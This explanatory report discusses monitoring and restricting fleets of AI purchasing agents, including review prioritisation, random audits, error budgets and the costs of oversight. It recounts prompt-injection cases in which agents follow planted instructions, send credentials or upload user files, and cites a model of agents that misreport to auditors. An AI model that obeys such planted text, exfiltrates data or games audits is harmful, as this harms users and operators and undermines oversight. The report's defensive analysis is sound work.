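Narrow permissions remove the need to watch for misuse of anything the agent can't reach. If a purchasing agent has no access to customer records, reviewers don't have to search its messages to suppliers for customer data. The software that grants access has to enforce the limit, because an agent may ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a system for giving agents budgets and authority, and it requires that software enforce the permissions.

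Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps with choosing which permissions to remove. It addresses prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or email contains instructions that the agent then follows. Until developers can reliably prevent this, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of three properties in a session:

- It reads untrustworthy material.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
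- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as human approval.

The agents in the invented fleet have all three, because they read strangers' websites, use the company's payment details and place orders. The company could divide the job between two agents. One would read the websites and pass on only a product number, a price and a supplier number. The other would pay, using bank details already on file. A fraudulent page could still mislead the first agent about the price, but it couldn't redirect the money to a new account. Meta notes that its rule doesn't protect against agents' ordinary mistakes, so someone would still have to check orders for wrong quantities.

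A cap on each order removes the need to watch for single large losses, but an agent can repeat a small loss many times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with a cap of 50,000 rupees per order. One supplier's page includes an instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent follows it and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A second cap, on monthly payments to each supplier, would stop the agent sooner.

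Delaying an agent's actions reduces the need for live monitoring. If payments to new suppliers wait an hour before they leave the account, reviewers can check them in hourly batches. The delay helps only if someone checks the payments before it ends. A right to return goods works in a similar way and may give reviewers weeks to check a purchase.

Limiting the number of agents caps the peak workload, and limiting their lifetime reduces how far back a reviewer has to search. If an agent ends after each purchase and keeps no memory, it can't carry a planted instruction into the next purchase. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a planted instruction in persistent memory reloads every time the agent starts. Short-lived agents that share a memory have the same problem, so someone still has to inspect that memory.

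A stop button doesn't detect trouble, so the operator still has to watch for it. But the operator needs to understand less before acting, because it can stop the agents first and investigate later. If a faulty price feed costs a company $1,000 a minute, stopping the agents after two minutes instead of an hour saves $58,000. Telukunta and colleagues recommend quarterly drills, with recorded times, for stopping groups of agents and the whole fleet.

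### Monitoring or restriction?

Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to decide how closely to monitor each deployment based on its risk. They object that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors. Others would rather restrict agents by design, so that operators rely less on noticing problems in time.

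An exercise at Anthropic supports restriction. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 trials. A monitor that compares an agent's actions with its user's instructions would have had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. A block on connections to unknown addresses would have stopped the transfer no matter who asked for it.

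Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions cover only the failures someone predicted, and another of Anthropic's cases supports them. Its office agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which it needs to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account without contacting an unapproved address.

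The reply is strongest against lists of forbidden actions, which cover only what somebody thought of. A limit on a quantity the operator cares about, such as spending, can also cover causes that nobody foresaw. For example, *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Claude lost over $1,000 while running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A $500 budget would have limited the loss without anyone having to predict these actions. But a budget doesn't prevent data leaks, so the operator still has to foresee which quantities matter.

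Restriction can also make monitoring harder. The virtual machine that isolated Claude Cowork from the rest of the computer also kept companies' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Administrators could retrieve logs afterwards, but that isn't live monitoring. An operator's restrictions also apply only to its own agents. Reid and colleagues find that as agents move from internal systems to open environments, more of the necessary controls lie outside the operator's reach.

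An operator should first withhold permissions that agents don't need for their job and that could lead to a large or irreversible loss. It can then focus its monitoring on what the agents must still be free to do, such as choosing between unfamiliar suppliers.

### Where to spend the next minute

Reviewers should spend their next minute on the action with the greatest

probability of harm × loss that review would prevent ÷ minutes needed

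Suppose 2,000 of the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions are large purchases, and these include 10 of the 20 harmful actions. One in 200 large purchases is harmful, compared with one in 19,800 other actions. If the ten reviewers check 1,800 large purchases a day and make no mistakes, they find an average of 9 harmful actions. If they spread the same number of checks evenly over all actions, they find an average of 0.18. If they recognise only half of the harmful actions they check, both figures halve, and checking large purchases is still 50 times as effective.

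The size of the loss matters too. Suppose the fleet's average loss of $2,000 per harmful action combines an average of $3,500 for large purchases with $500 for everything else. Here is how some actions would rank:

| Action (illustration) | Chance of harm | Loss that review would prevent | Minutes needed | Expected saving per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to a regular supplier's bank details | 1 in 500 | $20,000 | 2 | $20 |
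| Large purchase | 1 in 200 | $3,500 | 2 | $8.75 |
| Supply contract | 1 in 100 | $10,000 | 20 | $5 |
| Average small action | 1 in 19,800 | $500 | 2 | 1 cent |
| Suspicious payment that is already final | 1 in 50 | $0 | 2 | $0 |

The supply contract is the riskiest action that review can still stop, but it ranks third because it takes so long to check. The final payment ranks last, although investigating it could prevent similar payments later.

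The change of bank details ranks first because every later payment to that supplier depends on it. *BRA-Audit* (2026) applies this idea to groups of agents that use one another's work, placing a limited number of audits to minimise the unchecked information that later steps inherit. In a fleet with shared memories, an entry that 100 agents will read deserves more attention than a note that only its author will use.

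*Incentive-Responsive Agents* ranks types of check by how much each reduces log(1 − s) per unit of cost, where s is the estimated share of problems the check catches. By this measure, the most thorough check isn't always the best one to buy first. A check that catches 50% of problems for $1 scores 0.69 per dollar, while one that catches 90% for $10 scores 0.23, so the operator should buy the $1 check first and add the $10 one if money is left.

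An operator that can't estimate these probabilities could start by sorting actions by whether it can undo them. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' actions on five aspects of risk. Removing irreversibility lowered the score's rank correlation from 0.948 to 0.751, more than removing either the extent of possible damage or the uncertainty did. This is partly because the score multiplies everything else by irreversibility.

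### Why some checks have to stay random

If reviewers check only large purchases, they learn nothing about the other 198,000 actions, and the operator can't tell when its ranking has become wrong. Suppose fraudsters switch to small orders, and harmful actions outside the large purchases rise from 10 to 200 a day. The reviewers would still find 9 harmful actions a day and notice no change.

The company could instead use 1,600 checks for large purchases and the other 200 for a random sample of the remaining actions. It would find 8 harmful large purchases a day instead of 9. On average, the random checks would find the first harmful small order about five working days after the switch to small orders. An AI monitor that reads everything might raise an alarm sooner, unless it misses this kind of fraud.

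Random checks also keep agents from predicting what reviewers will skip, which is why *Incentive-Responsive Agents* randomises its audits after ranking them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest spreading random audits across an organisation's units. In the invented company, each of the ten teams could get 20 of the 200 random checks, so that every team is examined.

### Error budgets

An error budget is the number of failures an operator tolerates in a period before it restricts the system. Engineers who run online services use it to decide when to make risky changes. If N is the number of decisions, the budget is

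(1 − target success rate) × N

With a target of 99.99% and 200,000 actions a day, the invented fleet may have 0.0001 × 200,000 = 20 failures a day.

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in its book on running such services, treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum. A service that greatly exceeds its target has probably missed chances to add features or cut costs. Similarly, a fleet with only two failures a day may be more restricted than necessary. But the company shouldn't treat the other 18 as frauds it can ignore, especially if it can prevent them cheaply.

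Telukunta and colleagues extend the budget from outages to bad decisions, such as policy breaches and overspending. They also make the agents' autonomy depend on how much of the budget is left. The invented company could do this with a 30-day budget of 600 failures:

| Budget used (illustration) | What the agents may do |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 50% | Buy from any supplier within the spending caps |
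| 50% to 80% | Buy from new suppliers only with approval |
| 80% to 100% | Buy only from suppliers the company has used before |
| All of it | Repeat earlier orders only |

The right reliability target depends on what the agents do on their own. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. An agent that recommends chairs can therefore be allowed to fail much more often than one that buys them.

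The main weakness of an error budget is that it counts only the failures someone finds. If the company relied on 1,800 uniform random checks, it would find about five failures in 30 days and conclude that it had used less than 1% of its budget, when it had used all of it. Less monitoring would make the fleet look safer and lead the company to give the agents more autonomy.

The company could correct for this by scaling up the number of failures it finds in random checks. With 200 checks among 198,000 actions, each failure found would represent about 990, so a single one would exceed the month's budget. The company would get a better count by starting with the AI monitor's confirmed alarms, which cover most failures, and using random checks over a longer period to estimate the rest.

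The operator also needs evidence before it expands agents' autonomy. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests a method that releases AI answers to financial questions without review only when expert evaluations support doing so, with an error tolerance of 5%. With more evaluations, the share of tasks it automated rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, which still left about three-quarters to experts. About 1.20% of the released answers had errors. Simpler rules that waited for a run of high automatic scores either exceeded the tolerance or automated at most 1.30% of tasks.

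### Losses too rare to count

Counting failures gives an order for the wrong box of paper the same weight as a ruinous contract. If the hypothetical fleet takes 20 harmful actions in a day that cost $50 each, it uses its whole daily budget for harmful actions but loses only $1,000. If it takes one harmful action that costs $5 million, it uses 5% of that budget and still has a success rate of 99.9995%.

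Much also depends on what counts as a failure. Knight Capital's runaway trades nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight would have recorded one failure if it had counted faulty software installations, but millions if it had counted wrong orders. Even a daily tally of wrong orders would have come far too late, because the losses built up within 45 minutes.

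A budget in dollars would at least register the size of a loss, but an average can still hide the danger. Xu and colleagues therefore add a separate charge for extreme losses when they calculate an insurance premium for an agent's task. They use a measure called CVaR₉₅, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

| Task (illustration) | Expected loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
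| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of losing $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% chance of losing $1 million | $1,000 | $20,000 |

The two tasks have equal expected losses, but the second is ten times as bad by the other measure. In a test on 1,000 records of real coding agents, interventions based on what the agents were doing cut CVaR₉₅ by 72%. The researchers used their own rules to assign the dollar losses, because there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents yet. They also stress that insurance moves a loss to someone else without preventing it.

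Strict checks on critical actions help even when the budget is full. *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) describes a system that sets how closely to check an action based on the remaining budget and how critical the action is. A hard limit is better still for a loss the company couldn't survive. If the payment system blocks anything above $20,000, the company doesn't have to estimate how often an agent would try to send $5 million.

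### When oversight costs more than it saves

Overseeing agents can take people more work than the agents save them. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) measures this as the work people do to use and supervise an agent, divided by the work of doing the task by hand. If a buyer needs 15 minutes to write a supply contract but 20 minutes to check an agent's version, the ratio is 1.33. Unless the agent's version is better, the buyer should write the contract by hand.

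Xu and colleagues' rule for a single action is to intervene exactly when the expected loss avoided is at least the extra cost. In the invented fleet, a review costs $5. An average action has an expected loss of $2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20 cents, so reviewing it isn't worthwhile. Large purchases have an expected loss of $3,500 ÷ 200 = $17.50 each, so reviewing them is worthwhile if reviewers recognise at least 29% of the harmful ones.

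The whole fleet breaks even when the agents' savings cover the reviews and the remaining harm. This calculation leaves out the cost of AI monitors and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes:

| What reviewers check each day (illustration) | Cost of reviews | Remaining harm | Saving per action needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $0 | $40,000 | 20 cents |
| 1,800 random actions | $9,000 | $39,640 | 24 cents |
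| 1,800 large purchases | $9,000 | $8,500 | 9 cents |
| All 200,000 actions | $1,000,000 | $0 | $5 |

If an agent saves the company 50 cents per action, the fleet gains $82,500 a day when reviewers check large purchases but loses $900,000 a day when they check everything. The objection therefore applies to universal review, but not to all review. The random checks don't pay for themselves directly, but they provide the estimates that the other rows depend on.

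*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the possibility that errors spread. It calculates the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If h is less than c and β is positive, the cheapest share is

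a = (c − h) ÷ (2βh)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With β = 1.5 and expected harm at 30% of the review cost, the operator should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. At 80% of the review cost, it should leave only 8%.

With the invented fleet's averages of 20 cents and $5, the formula gives a share of 1, which means no reviews. This is bad advice because the averages combine large purchases with everything else. For large purchases alone, harm exceeds the review cost, so the company should review them all. The book therefore recommends a separate level of autonomy for each class of action. It also notes that nobody has measured these quantities in a real deployment.

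Small errors in such estimates can reverse the decision. If reviewing large purchases is worthwhile only when at least one in 700 is harmful, an operator would check them all at a measured rate of one in 690 and none at one in 710. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of workers who use AI, where slight changes in ability can move a worker from checking the AI's work to relying on it unchecked. An operator close to the break-even point should therefore reduce its reviews gradually and keep measuring.

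An operator should also expect pressure to stop reviewing agents altogether. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, which encourages companies to deploy agents without checks and let hidden risks accumulate. Unreviewed agents look cheap because these risks don't show up in the accounts until they cause a loss.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests an upper limit, based on a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb. They showed that, under broad assumptions, a company should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. The invented fleet's expected loss is $40,000 a day, so the limit is about $14,800 a day, which is more than the $9,000 cost of reviews. However, Gordon and Loeb studied information security, and a limit based on expected loss is too low for a company that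 one rare loss could ruin.

### When to run fewer agents

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy as something that uses up money, tolerance for failure and human attention. A fleet is too large if any one of these runs out, even if there is plenty of the other two.

In the invented fleet, each agent makes two large purchases a day, and the ten reviewers can check all the large purchases of 900 agents. The last 100 agents make another 200 large purchases a day, which nobody checks. Together, these 100 agents take an average of two harmful actions a day, one of them a large purchase, which cost the company $4,000. Running them without further review is worthwhile only if they save more than 20 cents per action.

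Hiring an eleventh reviewer is usually better than removing the 100 agents. At 180 checks a day, the reviews cost $900 and prevent $3,150 of harm, which lowers the break-even saving for these agents to 9 cents per action. A smaller fleet is better if qualified reviewers aren't available, or if the last agents do work worth very little. Companies tend to automate their most valuable tasks first, so even if the average saving is 50 cents per action, the last 100 agents may save only 5 cents.

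Harm from interactions can also justify a smaller fleet. Suppose this harm grows with the square of the number of agents and reaches $60,000 a day at 1,000 agents, while the rest of the fleet's gains and costs grow in proportion to its size:

| Number of agents (illustration) | Gain before interactions | Harm from interactions | Net gain per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | $33,000 | $9,600 | $23,400 |
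| 690 | $56,925 | $28,566 | $28,359 |
| 1,000 | $82,500 | $60,000 | $22,500 |

The company still makes money with 1,000 agents, but it would make more with 690. If it can separate the agents' shared memories and budgets, it may be able to reduce the harm without shrinking the fleet.

If agents adjust their behavior to the chance of an audit, the operator has another reason to keep the fleet small. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* models agents that can gain by misreporting their type to an auditor with a fixed budget. When the budget is below a threshold proportional to the number of agents, every agent claims to be the highest type. An operator that adds agents without adding audits could fall below this threshold and see a sudden rise in misreporting, although it isn't clear that today's agents weigh their chances of an audit in this way.

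Shrinking the fleet is a poor way to prevent rare disasters. If each agent has the same small, independent chance of signing a ruinous contract, halving the fleet roughly halves the company's risk. Taking away the agents' authority to sign contracts removes that risk, and all 1,000 can keep buying paper.
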